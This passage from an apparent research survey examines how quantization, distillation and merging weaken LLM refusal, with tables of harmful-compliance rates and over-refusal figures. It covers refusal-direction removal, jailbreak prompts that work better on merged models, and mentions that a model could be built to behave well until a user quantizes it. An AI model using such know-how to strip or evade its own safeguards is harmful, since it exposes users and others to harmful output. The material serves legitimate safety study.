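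The formula predicted somewhat too many flips for all of these models, but it could fail badly for chat models that Shewale and colleagues used as judges. One flipped 37.6% of its decisions when the formula predicted 23.6%. Since these judges are more like the models that refuse requests, the formula is only a rough guide to refusal. The tendency of flips to occur in close decisions seems more dependable. In one model that *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested on multiple-choice decisions, the 16.3% of questions it was least sure about accounted for 86% to 100% of the flips.

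Quantization may also change margins systematically. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues found quantization shrank margins roughly in proportion in 16 language models, so that a lead of 2 might become 1.4. Shrinkage alone can't reverse a decision, but it lets less noise reverse one. In the model *Sirius-Tiamat* studied, quantization instead shifted margins downwards. If noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a downward shift of 1 reduces a lead of 2 to 1 and raises the chance of a flip from 2.3% to 15.9%.

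Neither explanation requires a suppressive component, because rounding treats a weight that promotes refusal the same way as one that inhibits harmful answers, and the margin formula uses only the difference between two scores. A drop in refusals after quantization is therefore not, on its own, evidence that refusal depends on suppressive components.

### When quality survives and refusal does not

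*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format to see whether ordinary quality checks would catch a loss of refusal. The combinations covered six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, in GGUF at several precisions and in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. The quality measures included how closely each model's output matched reference answers, and the safety tests included harmful requests from AdvBench.

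In nine combinations, refusal fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while quality stayed within two points of the original or improved. Kadadekar calls these cases "hidden danger" because they would pass a check of quality alone. The table shows all nine, plus Mistral-7B at 2 bits, which narrowly missed the quality limit.

| Model | Format | Change in quality | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
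| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | GGUF, 2-bit | −2.1 | −11.4 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions are on the list. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B are excluded because they lost quality as well as refusal, and an ordinary check would detect the loss of quality.

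Refusal rates changed much less in GGUF files than in AWQ and GPTQ models. As judged by a language model, no GGUF file at 4 bits or above changed its refusal rate by more than 2.7 points, though one of the six 4-bit files failed Kadadekar's wider safety checks. The largest changes were 8.2 points at 3 bits and 16.4 at 2 bits, compared with 56.8 for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. AWQ and GPTQ also store weights in about 4 bits, so the number of bits can't explain the difference.

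Some of the difference may not come from rounding. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files through Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ versions through other software, but used only one baseline per model. If the programs formatted the prompts differently, the effect would look like damage from quantization. The eight-point rise in quality for Llama-3.2-1B is also suspicious because rounding rarely improves a model that much.

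The size of the drops also depends on the measure, and the table's refusal rates do not come from the judge. By the judge's count, refusal rates changed by at most 8.2 points in every 3-bit file, so the 3-bit Llama would not meet the 10-point threshold for hidden danger. The judge still confirmed very large drops in at least one AWQ and one GPTQ version. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 91% of the AdvBench responses, and using its labels did not change the category of any of the ten cases.

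Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety across the compressed versions of each model. For all 36 pairs of measures, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. With six models, about 97% of pairs would show mixed signs if quality and safety were unrelated, so this result is not surprising, but it doesn't support using quality as a proxy for safety.

Other work supports the same conclusion without relying on this comparison between programs. Agnihotri and colleagues found that refusal, instruction-following and willingness to deceive declined independently in Qwen3-4B. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, left the weights unchanged and quantized the key–value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity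 rose by only 3%. They tested 11 models with up to 72 billion parameters and found no bit width that was safe for all of them.

### Why a preserved direction is not enough

Chhabra and Khalili found that the refusal direction hardly moves when a model is quantized to 8 bits, and took this as the reason such models stay mostly safe. Kadadekar repeated the measurement on 17 uncompressed, AWQ and GPTQ models. Cosine similarity with the original direction was above 0.97 in every quantized model, including those whose refusal rate had fallen by more than 50 points, and it did not distinguish the dangerous versions from the others.

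A cosine of 0.97 means an angle of about 14 degrees. If the signal keeps its length, 97% of it still lies along the original direction, so the rotation alone is unlikely to have caused such large losses. The cosine doesn't measure the signal's strength or whether the later layers still turn the signal into a refusal. It also compares averages over many requests, which can stay the same while borderline requests switch from refusal to compliance.

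Another possibility is that quantization moves harmful and harmless requests by the same amount along the direction. Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels this shift. In a test on artificial data in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026), shifting every score equally left the ranking of the two groups unchanged but lowered accuracy at a fixed cutoff from 73.5% to 55.0%. If a model refuses whenever the signal passes a threshold, such a shift could make it answer harmful requests that it still represents as clearly different from harmless ones.

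It is also difficult to say what counts as a high cosine. Researchers estimate the direction from a limited number of requests, so two estimates from the same model won't match exactly. If someone splits the requests into halves and computes a direction from each, the expected cosine is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d},$$

where $n$ is the number of requests in each group, $d$ is now the number of dimensions in the residual stream, and $\rho$ is the distance between the two groups' averages, relative to the typical spread of one dimension within a group. For one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Varshney measured $\rho$ at 61.3 with 256 requests per group and 1,536 dimensions. This makes $\kappa$ about 627 and the expected cosine 0.994. With 89 requests per group it is only 0.982.

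Reported similarities therefore mean little without the number of requests used to compute them. Varshney compared the directions of the original and quantized models using 89 requests per group. The cosine was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.965 at 4 bits. In the 4-bit model, directions computed from two halves of the requests had an average cosine of 0.980, with a spread of 0.005, so the drop to 0.965 was too large to be estimation noise, and the direction had rotated by about 15 degrees. It is unknown whether this rotation changed the model's refusals, because Varshney withheld those results until someone could check the phrase matcher against human judgment.

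### Other warning signs inside the model

Kadadekar tried three more internal measurements on the same 17 models. A model's uncertainty about the first token of its reply didn't separate dangerous versions from harmless ones, and neither did changes in how well its confidence matched its accuracy.

The remaining one looked at individual neurons. In each layer it examined, Kadadekar selected the 5% of neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless requests. Quantization error in these neurons was on average 1.39 times as large as in the others, a difference far too large to be due to chance. This gives some support to the idea that compression damages safety more than other abilities. But the ratio was about the same in the dangerous versions as in the rest, so it can't explain why only some versions lost refusal. The neurons also respond to harmful requests but don't necessarily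 control refusal, much like the attention heads that recognize harm in Llama-2-chat.

The wording of refusals was a more useful sign. Safety-trained models often begin their refusals in the same few ways, and the dangerous versions tended to lose this consistency. In the GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. Kadadekar combined four such features into a score:

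$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the size of the change in feature $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is larger for features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. The features are the share of refusals with the most common opening, the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals, how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings, and the average length of a refusal.

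A cutoff of 0.10 flagged all ten cases in the table and put 23 of the 45 compressed versions in a low-risk group. Counting different openings alone caught nine of the ten, so most of the benefit comes from one simple feature. Kadadekar chose the features and cutoff on these same models, and the score might do worse on others. The score also requires collecting responses to harmful requests from both the original and the compressed model, which is already much of the work of comparing their refusal rates directly.

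### Size or pattern of the error

A 4-bit version of a model differs from the original by one particular set of rounding errors. If refusal is fragile to errors in general, any other set of errors of the same size should weaken it about as much. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this on models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

At 4 bits, harmful compliance changed significantly in two of the three models, rising in one and falling in the other. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B did not change on that test, but its harmful compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8% on prompts built from tactics real users have tried to get around refusals. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change on either test.

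Kaya then built models with artificial errors. In one, Kaya subtracted the real rounding error instead of adding it. Six others used random errors of the same size, made by shuffling the real errors within small groups of weights or by drawing new ones from a normal distribution. The table shows the change in harmful compliance from the original model, in percentage points, on the test where each model had changed.

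| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same error with the sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| 4-bit GGUF | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The random errors had almost no effect on average, though individual ones moved Llama by −7.3 to +6.5 points. The reversed errors moved both models in the opposite direction from the real error, although neither change was statistically significant alone. The effect of the real error therefore depends on its pattern as well as its size. Each quantized version shifts the margins of many requests in the same direction and adds noise that varies between requests.

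These results count against a strong version of the worry about suppressive components, in which unusually fragile weights hold back harmful answers. If that were true, most errors of this size should have damaged those weights and made the models more compliant, but on average the random errors did not increase compliance. The evidence is limited to two small models with six random errors each, and coarser quantization could still do general damage to refusal.

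Even 8-bit rounding changed the judgments for 9.6% of requests in Qwen2.5-3B, but harmful compliance rose by only 0.7 points, which was not significant. These figures imply that about 6% of the safe responses became harmful and about 25% of the harmful ones became safe. The changes nearly cancelled out because there were far more safe responses to begin with. On this test, harmful answers evidently had smaller margins than refusals did, so noise need not reduce refusal even when most responses are refusals.

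The strength of the refusal signal didn't reliably predict compliance either. Ordinary 4-bit rounding weakened the signal in Qwen2.5-3B, but one of the random errors weakened it nearly as much without making the model more compliant. Across 15 versions, Kaya found no significant correlation between signal strength and compliance. By contrast, in two of the mixture-of-experts models that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues studied, restoring the signal removed most of the extra compliance that came from the first token. The signal can strongly affect compliance in one model and still poorly predict which compressed versions are dangerous.

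Error in predicting text also fails to identify the affected versions. When Kaya halved the real rounding error in Llama-3.2-3B, the model predicted text almost as well as the original, but its compliance with harmful requests had already fallen by 5.8 points. The full 4-bit version also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the same style as the harmful ones, but refused plainly worded harmless requests about as often as before, so the fall in compliance did not mean that the model had become better at recognizing harm.

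The quantization method alone doesn't determine how much refusal changes. Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B refused 22.7 points less often, while Kaya's showed almost no change. The two tests used different prompts and software, but a result for one AWQ file still may not apply to another. Because the pattern of rounding errors affects a model's behavior, someone can deliberately prepare a model that behaves well until a user quantizes it.

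### From early reassurance to mixed results

In 2024, Hong and colleagues ran the first broad tests of trustworthiness in compressed models. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports that Hong's team found quantization generally safer than pruning, and that Llama-2 models at 4 bits or more kept or even improved their fairness. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites the same work for the finding that 4-bit quantization can preserve or improve trustworthiness. Fairness and refusal can change separately, so these results were never strong evidence that refusal would survive in other models.

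A year later, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues introduced a harder test, OpenSafetyMini, in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025). They took an existing set of English safety questions and asked GPT-4o to estimate how likely a model would be to refuse each one on ethical grounds. They kept questions that scored at least 50 out of 100, then removed unclear ones by hand, leaving 1,067. The table shows the percentage of responses that a language model judged safe.

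| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK, which leaves some of the most important weights unquantized, did not measurably reduce Llama's safety. Human raters also found little difference, judging 7.8% of the quantized model's responses unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the original. But QUIK was the worst 4-bit method for Mistral, where it lowered the share of safe responses by 8.4 percentage points. The best method therefore depends on the model. AQLM, which stores groups of weights as entries in a shared codebook, preserved Llama's safety better at 2 bits than QUIP# did at 4.

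The same experiments show that a safety test can easily miss the problem. Kharinaev and colleagues included a version of Llama with its refusal direction removed. Only 63.3% of its responses on OpenSafetyMini were safe, yet it scored 73.9% on multiple-choice questions about safety, the same as the original model. This shows that a model can identify the safe option in a multiple-choice test and still answer harmful requests.

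At 2 bits, incoherence becomes a larger part of the problem. The human raters found unsafe content in 13.5% of responses from the 2-bit QUIP# version of Llama. Another 6.3% were gibberish or repeated text, compared with 0.7% for the original model. Zhou, Cao and colleagues, in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, distinguish two kinds of failure that fit this pattern. In the milder kind, the model still performs the same computations but with less precise information, so weak refusals might fail while strong ones survive. In the more severe kind, the computations break down, and the model loses refusals as part of a general failure.

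Some models keep refusing even at very low precision. *QuantiBias* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B refused 98% of directly harmful requests at every precision down to about 1.1 bits per weight, while its score on a general knowledge test fell from 95.2% to 87.7%. A large model could have wide enough margins on obviously harmful requests to tolerate a lot of error. But the model did not keep all of its safety behavior. Social bias in its open-ended answers had already increased at 2 bits, before its general ability declined.

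Refusals of harmless requests show a similar spread between models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) found an average over-refusal rate of 18.6% before quantization and 19.1% at 4 bits. But this average hides changes large enough to matter to users of individual models. The rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

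### Refusal in other languages

Most of these tests use English, the language of much of the models' safety training. Al Hakim and colleagues asked three models for harmful help in English, Korean and Arabic before and after quantization. The table shows the percentage of safe responses with 4-bit GPTQ.

| Model | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3% → 78.7% | 15.2% → 6.9% | 31.9% → 15.3% |
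| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% → 87.0% | 81.3% → 74.5% | 81.4% → 72.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.9% → 93.4% | 50.9% → 43.9% | 57.1% → 55.8% |

The losses were larger in Korean and Arabic than in English for every model. Qwen lost 6.8 points in Korean and 9.1 in Arabic, but testing it only in English would have revealed no problem. AWQ usually caused smaller losses, but Llama still lost 2.6 points in English, 5.6 in Korean and 7.2 in Arabic.

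Llama's GPTQ results need some caution because quantization damaged much more than refusal. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell from 76.5% to 34.7%. Al Hakim and colleagues also counted nonsensical or irrelevant responses as neither safe nor unsafe, so a lower share of safe responses doesn't necessarily mean more harmful answers. Qwen is better evidence about refusal, because its accuracy on the same questions fell by only 2.3 points.

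SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method that quantizes a model's activations as well as its weights, produced an even clearer example of a misleading score. It left Gemma giving consistently invalid responses, yet two automatic classifiers scored the model as complying with 100% of harmful requests. Al Hakim and colleagues excluded that version from the rest of their analysis.

Thin margins could explain the difference between languages. If safety training in English carries over only partly to Korean, refusals in Korean would have smaller margins, and the same rounding error would reverse more of them. Calibrating on mostly English text could have a similar effect, because AWQ and GPTQ would then be less accurate on weights that matter mainly for other languages. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure the margins in each language before quantization, then repeat the quantization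 with Korean and Arabic calibration text.

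## What distillation and merging do to refusal

Pruning and quantization damage the weights of a model that already refuses. Distillation trains a second model, the student, to imitate the original, and merging averages the original's weights with another model's. Refusal can therefore disappear because the student never copied the mechanism behind it or because the average contains only part of that mechanism, even though the original is undamaged.

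### What a student copies

A common form of distillation adds two losses. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, use

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}.$$

For a single token, these are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\ln q(y), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

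where $p$ is the teacher's probability for each token $v$, $q$ is the student's, and $y$ is the next token of a reference answer. Suppose that token is "Paris", the teacher gives it 90% and the student 60%, and one other token takes the rest. The first loss is 0.51 and the second 0.23, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the total is 0.37.

If every training prompt is harmless, the student isn't trained to refuse, and even including refusals doesn't guarantee that it learns the teacher's mechanism. For example, if every refused prompt mentions a weapon, the student could match the teacher perfectly on the training data by refusing whenever a weapon is named, but still help with forged documents. Because a student can copy a teacher's behavior without copying the mechanism behind it, researchers have also tried using distillation to make unlearning last.

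How distillation affects refusal depends on the student's starting model. A base model has had only pretraining, so it has no safety mechanism to lose and can learn refusal only from the distillation data. A chat model already refuses harmful requests. Training it on harmless prompts doesn't directly train it to stop refusing, but the same weights handle harmless and harmful requests, so its refusals can change as a side effect.

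### Harmless lessons that weaken refusal

Budathoki and colleagues studied students that already refused harmful requests before distillation. They distilled chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters into smaller chat models from the same families, using 11,435 harmless instructions with reference answers. They trained one version on text with the chat template's markers and the other on plain text. The table shows the percentage of SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests that each student answered in each format.

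| Student | Test format | Before | Trained on plain text | Trained with chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Chat | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Plain | 35.2 | 50.6 | 54.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Chat | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Plain | 19.9 | 41.0 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Chat | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Plain | 44.9 | 57.7 | 54.1 |

When the test used the chat format, training with the chat markers damaged refusal more in every family. The researchers suggest that models associate refusal with the markers, and that thousands of harmless chats weaken the association. They recommend considering plain text for training and the chat format for deployment. The plain-format results make this recommendation look less safe, because students trained on plain text had also lost refusals, which the chat-format test hardly showed.

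On another benchmark, HarmBench, compliance rose from 12.2% to 39.8% in Llama and from 17.7% to 30.8% in Qwen after training with markers. Llama's result after training without markers, 29.8%, is doubtful because two other versions of the distillation loss gave about 12.5%, almost the same as before training.

Much of this damage occurs even without a teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same chats, without the second loss, raised SORRY-Bench compliance to 53.2% in Gemma and 41.7% in Qwen, slightly more than distillation did. Wei and colleagues saw similar erosion when they fine-tuned Llama-2-chat on ordinary instructions. On HarmBench, however, distillation did more harm than fine-tuning in Llama (39.8% against 22.5%) and Gemma (19.6% against 13.3%).

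The teacher's format also mattered. In Gemma, compliance was 18.3% when only the student saw the markers, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. Budathoki and colleagues call the student's format the main cause, but from these figures, most of the damage seems to occur only when both models see the markers.

Training with markers rotated the refusal direction, leaving it with a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.75 to the original, compared with at least 0.97 after training on plain text. The separation between harmful and harmless prompts along each model's own refusal direction fell by half in Gemma, 30% in Qwen and only 9% in Llama. Some of this movement may have little to do with refusal, because the harmless prompts in the measurement came from the same collection as the training data, and learning to answer those prompts could have shifted their average.

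A small experiment on 40 harmful requests gives better evidence that the mechanism survived. Removing the refusal direction from the students trained with markers raised compliance from 25% to 62.5% in Gemma and from 20% to 55% in Qwen, so these students still relied on the direction to refuse, even though they refused less often. Removing it from Llama made many answers incoherent, so the Llama result is hard to interpret.

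### When the teacher's refusals are weak

A student can also pick up a teacher's weakness from harmless answers. Researchers call this transfer of traits through unrelated text subliminal learning. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured it for refusal in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They weakened the refusal signal in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by varying amounts, collected the models' answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained students from the same families on those answers.

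They then gave the teachers and students 100 harmful requests. The transfer ratio compares the student's rise in compliance with the teacher's. The most weakened Qwen teacher complied with 92% of requests, up from 4%. Its student complied with 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unmodified teacher, so the ratio is

$$\frac{60-6}{92-4} = 0.61.$$

For Llama, the highest ratio was 0.32, and the effect appeared to have a threshold. A teacher that complied with 45% of requests produced a student that complied with only 5%, while a teacher that complied with 94% produced a student that complied with 25%. König and colleagues did not test a random disturbance of the same size, so part of the effect could come from oddities in the disturbed teachers' text that are unrelated to refusal.

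The students of unmodified teachers complied with 2% of requests in Llama and 6% in Qwen, about as few as their teachers, so distillation on harmless data need not weaken refusal much. These students trained on answers close to those they would have written anyway, whereas the students in the experiments with chat markers had to learn a new style from more than ten times as many examples. The teachers in the chat-marker experiments were also fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning the 9-billion-parameter Gemma on the same chats had raised its own compliance by 34 points. Subliminal transfer from these teachers could therefore account for some of their students' loss of refusal.

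### Safe answers that made students less safe

The obvious remedy is to add harmful prompts to the training data and use a teacher that handles them well. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ten languages. The researchers collected answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts from OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of their test prompts. They fine-tuned three chat models on the text of these answers, without the teacher's probabilities, and tested them on 3,150 other prompts. Some of the test languages were not in the training data.

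All three students gave more unsafe answers than before, though the change in Llama was within the variation between training runs. The researchers then suspected that the teacher's more nuanced answers were the cause, such as careful discussions of controversial history or answers that stayed inside a risky role-play. A language model classed 33.1% of the teacher's answers as these "boundary" cases and 57.2% as simple refusals. The table compares training on all the answers with training on the simple refusals alone.

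| Student and measure | Before | All answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, unsafe answers | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, math accuracy | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, unsafe answers | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, math accuracy | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, unsafe answers | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, math accuracy | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

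Zhang and colleagues attribute the lost safety mainly to general forgetting, citing the fall in math accuracy, but their results don't support this well. Llama and Gemma lost nearly the same amount of math accuracy, yet unsafe answers rose by 1.4 points in one and 16.6 in the other. After training on simple refusals, math accuracy was still low, but two of the students had become safer than they were at the start. The content of the training answers evidently matters more than forgetting. A large, careful teacher can discuss a dangerous subject without revealing anything dangerous, but a small student may learn only to discuss it.

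The training set of simple refusals was also smaller, which could explain some of the improvement. A student trained only on refusals might refuse harmless requests too, and neither measure would show this.

Part of the increase in Qwen's unsafe answers came from improved fluency, not from losing a safeguard. Before distillation, 87% of its answers in Swahili were incoherent or irrelevant. After distillation, that share fell, and the share of unsafe answers rose by about the same amount.

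### Students of reasoning models

Distillation is also a standard way to give small models the step-by-step reasoning of large ones. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, by training a Qwen model on text written by its reasoning model R1. According to *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), the distilled model refused 1.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, while two versions with added safety training refused 41.2% and 36.4%.

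Additional safety training also made the model better at refusing harmful goals that it had to piece together from scattered fragments. One would expect this if the distilled model had learned little refusal in the first place. But a low over-refusal rate doesn't establish that, because it could also mean that the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests well. Researchers would have to test the same student before and after distillation to tell whether it never learned to refuse or lost refusals it had.

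### Task vectors

Merging needs no training data, and its effect on refusal depends largely on which model's weights stay at full strength. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}.$$

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, write a basic merge as the base weights plus several scaled task vectors,

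$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i.$$

If the base is a pretrained model and the only task vector is the full weight change that turned it into a chat model, merging gives a weighted average of the two models. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a weight that safety training raised from 0.42 to 0.44 becomes 0.43. The merge halves the changes that taught the model to refuse but keeps the base weights, which contain everything it learned in pretraining, including how to write harmful answers. Averaging can therefore weaken refusal more than knowledge even if refusal isn't fragile.

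A mechanism with several steps shrinks faster. Suppose a suppressor uses one new weight to detect a harmful request and another to lower the harmful answer's score, and both were zero before safety training. Merging multiplies each by $\lambda$, so the suppressor's strength falls to $\lambda^2$. In the earlier example, the harmful answer scored 8, the refusal 5, and the suppressor subtracted 4. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the suppressor subtracts 3.24, which leaves the harmful answer at 4.76, and the model narrowly refuses. With $\lambda = 0.8$, it subtracts 2.56 and the harmful answer wins with 5.44. (This assumes that the refusal keeps its own score of 5.)

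If the base is instead a chat model and the task vectors contain skills such as math, the base weights already contain refusal at full strength. Merging then weakens refusal only if the task vectors interfere with it.

All of this assumes that the two models share a starting point. The neurons of separately trained models don't line up because, as Song and Zheng explain, reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's behavior unchanged, so nothing pushes two models towards the same order. If neuron 1 detects harm and neuron 2 detects French in one model, and the other model has them the other way round, averaging gives two neurons that each respond weakly to both. For two models with a shared starting point, Song and Zheng also give a limit on how much averaging can raise the loss:

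$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{avg}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \tfrac{K}{8}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2,$$

where $K$ limits how sharply the loss curves. Halving the distance between the models cuts the limit to a quarter. But it applies only to the loss in the formula, and a low loss on ordinary text doesn't guarantee that a model still refuses.

### Averaging a chat model with its base

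People have good reasons to average a chat model with its base. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) reports that chat training made models badly overconfident and that averaging reversed part of this overconfidence. On one difficult knowledge test, some averages of the Gemma-3-12B chat and base models were also more accurate than either original model.

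Hu and colleagues then tested the safety of the averages at steps of 0.1. They used ToxiGen, a toxicity test on which higher scores are safer, and WMDP, which measures knowledge of hazardous subjects. The table shows selected results for Gemma-3-12B and its accuracy at following instructions.

| Share of chat model ($\lambda$) | Toxicity safety | Hazardous knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
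| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 67.1 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 |
| 1 (chat model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 |

The first 10% of base weights removed 65% of chat training's gain on the toxicity score, but less than 2% of its gain in instruction-following. Qwen-2.5-7B showed a similar drop in safety, from 82.8 to 58.1. If dilution were proportional, both gains would have fallen by about 10%, and the two-step suppressor above would have lost 19% of its strength. A behavior that depends on a threshold could fail this suddenly, as in the example with scores of 4.76 and 5.44.

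Of all the merging results, this one looks most like the loss of a fragile safeguard. But neither safety test measures refusal of harmful requests, and Gemma's toxicity score hardly changes between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, which suggests that the test has a floor. The hazardous-knowledge scores are almost identical in the base and chat versions of Gemma and stay within three points across the sweep, so chat training had not erased any of this knowledge for averaging to restore.

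Hu and colleagues argue that averaging adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model and no average is less safe than it. Their own figures for Qwen show averages that are slightly less safe, scoring between 57.8 and 59.3 on toxicity against the base model's 60.3. Their argument also overlooks that an average can be more useful than the base model. Gemma with 10% base weights follows instructions about four times as reliably as the base model, so it would be more helpful to someone with a harmful request.

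### Adding skills to a chat model

In a 2024 paper subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", Hammoud and colleagues found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones could compromise the merged model's safety. This raises the question of whether merging only aligned models is also risky.

Ma and colleagues merged three chat models with either a math skill or an "uncensored" fine-tune, whose makers had removed its refusals, and gave the merged models 400 harmful requests. The uncensored fine-tune raised compliance from 20% to as much as 61% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17% to 54% in Llama-3.1-8B. The math skill appeared to make both models safer, lowering compliance to as little as 9% in Qwen and 7% in Llama, but the researchers attribute most of this drop to how their judges scored requests for copyrighted text. Mistral-7B complied with 48% of requests before merging, and both kinds of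 merge raised this to between 51% and 65%.

Mistral's weak refusals may have had such small margins that any disturbance could reverse them. Only about 0.1% of the math task vector's squared length lay along the weight directions that control refusal. When Ma and colleagues merged Qwen with a model that had lost its refusals through further training, the overlap was equally small but compliance rose from 20% to 47%, so a small overlap doesn't guarantee safety. As in the pruning experiments, a model seems able to lose refusal through more than one set of weights.

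Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, report a more reassuring result. They fine-tuned six chat models separately on five ordinary tasks, including math and coding, and merged the results in pairs. On plain harmful requests from AdvBench, the merged models' average harmful compliance was between 0 and 0.04, or at most 4% if these are fractions. Refusal stayed strong because the models in each pair shared a chat model as their base, and gentle fine-tuning on harmless tasks did not disturb it much.

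AdvBench requests are blatantly harmful, so they wouldn't show whether a model refuses by a smaller margin. Prompts designed to defeat refusal worked more often on the merged models than on the individual fine-tuned models, but the comparison is unfair because Zhe and colleagues had developed those prompts on other merged models. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, merged models often inherited this kind of weakness from their base models. One kind of attack raised Qwen's compliance from 24% to 48% before merging and from 10% to 28% after a math merge.

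### When refusal takes over

Merging can also make refusal stronger than the behaviors it competes with. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the small chat model Gemma-3-1B. One learned to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts from 0 to 3, and the other learned to refuse disguised harmful requests. They merged the two with equal weights, using four common methods. The table shows all but SLERP, which follows a curved path between the models and gave almost the same results as plain averaging.

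| Model | Correct harm grades | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

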